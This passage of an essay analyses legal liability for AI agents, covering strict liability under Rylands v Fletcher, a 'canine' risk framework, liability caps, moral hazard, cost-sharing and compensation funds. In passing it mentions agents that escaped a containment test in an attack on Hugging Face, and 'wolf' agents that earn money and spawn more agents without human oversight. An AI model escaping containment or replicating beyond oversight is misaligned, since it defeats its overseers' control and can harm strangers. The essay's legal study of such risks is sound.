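Product law gets complicated because it assigns liability first to the maker, while some older rules assign it to whoever keeps a dangerous thing. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, water from a new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he hadn't been careless himself, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. IMDA notes that Singapore's courts have applied the rule to hot works, such as welding.

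The rule is attractive for self-improving agents because it applies regardless of who made the water or whether it was defective, so a keeper would be liable for an agent in whatever state it had reached. Some of IMDA's members found the comparison useful, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the reservoir case because agents got out of a test that was supposed to contain them. The surveyors' office is much less similar, since the manager had given the agent an open email account and nothing escaped. The English rule also protects interests in land, so a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a stolen password or a lost contract.

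Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts systems by the risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
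| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without meaningful human oversight |

Weinstock proposes making owners responsible for AI agents classed as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls", with closer regulation of the pit bulls. Regulators would keep agents classed as "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" listing each agent's owner, permissions, capabilities and authority.

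The home-care agent went from Pomeranian to pit bull when the company connected the alarm line, whereas a dog stays the same breed after it is sold. A tag listing the agent's capabilities at the time of sale would soon have been wrong, so the scaffolding would need to update the tag whenever the agent gained a tool. Harvard Magazine presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but I'd call those agents escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them, ran them and eventually stopped them. The difference matters because a company could otherwise make its agents ownerless, and perhaps cheaper to run, by losing control of them.

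### Unlimited exposure and moral hazard

Some members of IMDA's group worried about open-ended claims, and this worry is more serious for agents than for ordinary products. An exploding kettle injures the people near it, whereas an agent with internet access can harm thousands of strangers in ways that nobody can list in advance. Faced with such claims, companies might keep useful agents off the market, or only the largest could afford to sell them.

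The reply to this objection is to limit the liability but keep it strict. IMDA suggests restricting it to high-risk uses or consumer sales, capping the amount, or covering only victims within a set number of steps from the agent. In the Alice case, a one-step limit would cover harm to the hacked cloud provider but not to its customers.

The Directive forbids financial caps and instead limits liability by the type of loss. This suits cars and medical devices but works badly for office agents, which mostly cause financial loss, leak data or harm companies. I think a cap would be better for these agents, because it would reduce only the largest claims, whereas the Directive's limit eliminates nearly all claims.

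The other worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Users might supervise their agents less if the vendor always paid, and developers might test less if courts treated careful and careless companies alike.

Strict liability still gives developers a reason to take care, because they pay less when they cause fewer accidents. Suppose a precaution costs £50 a year and prevents an average of £80 a year in harm. A strictly liable developer saves £30 a year by taking it, even though no court asks whether the developer was careful. If the precaution prevents only £40 of harm, the developer won't take it under either strict liability or negligence, but strict liability makes the developer pay the £40 instead of leaving the loss with the victim. This reasoning fails if the developer would go bankrupt before paying, since it then has little reason to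 prevent the largest harms.

The argument about users is stronger, but making the vendor strictly liable doesn't have to excuse careless users. Under the Directive, a court can reduce an injured person's compensation if she was careless herself, for instance by not installing a safety update. A stranger's compensation isn't reduced because a third party, such as the agent's user, helped cause the harm. The stranger can still sue a careless user for negligence, and national law may let the vendor recover part of the compensation from that user.

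### Dividing the cost

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive lets the injured client recover the full amount from any of them, whether that is the care company, the vendor or the maker of a defective component. The companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law, which is called contribution. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of causal responsibility can't set the shares, since three parties can each score 1. IMDA suggests considering how much control each company had, but warns that the technical evidence could prolong litigation.

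The AI LEAD Act is unclear about how much the developer and deployer would each owe. It would hold them "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that each is liable for the whole loss, but only for "the portion of harm" that each one's conduct caused. If courts followed the second phrase, the victim would have to prove each company's share and would lose part of her compensation if either went bankrupt.

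Another solution is to name one company in advance that always pays first and then recovers what it can from the others. IMDA would choose this company for its wealth or its closeness to the harm. These criteria can conflict. In the home-care case, the care company is closest to the client, but the model's developer is probably far richer. I would choose the vendor in that case, because it has contracts with both sides and can keep the records needed to recover the money. If an operator has assembled its own agent, there is no vendor to choose.

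Tool suppliers are often small, and a single claim could ruin one. If a small company's software becomes part of a larger product, the Directive allows the larger manufacturer to agree not to recover money from the small company. The injured person can still sue both. Such an agreement makes it easier for small suppliers to sell tools and gives the larger manufacturer a reason to test them before connecting them to an agent.

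Insurance helps victims only if they can claim on it. According to Mondaq, an Italian decree in force since September 30, 2026, lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly and creates a rebuttable presumption of causation. When the German parliament passed its new product law, it also asked the government, in a non-binding resolution, to examine compulsory insurance for foreign manufacturers' EU representatives, who are liable in the manufacturers' place. According to A&O Shearman, the government is also to consider a privately funded compensation fund.

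A compensation fund could pay victims without anyone having to decide who made the latest version of an agent. The Directive allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for people injured by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government funds for harm from agents that nobody can trace to a human.

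The cost could be modest. If a million firms' agents badly harmed 100 outsiders a year, as in the earlier example, compensation of £40,000 each would come to £4 million, or £4 per firm. But many of those firms would probably use the same model, and a faulty update that made such harm 100 times as common would raise the bill to £400 million. The fund would therefore need large reserves or its own insurance. A flat fee would not reflect differences in risk, so the fund could charge more to a firm whose agent installs whatever code it finds than to one whose agent only drafts letters. It could also recover its payments from anyone who turned out to have been careless.
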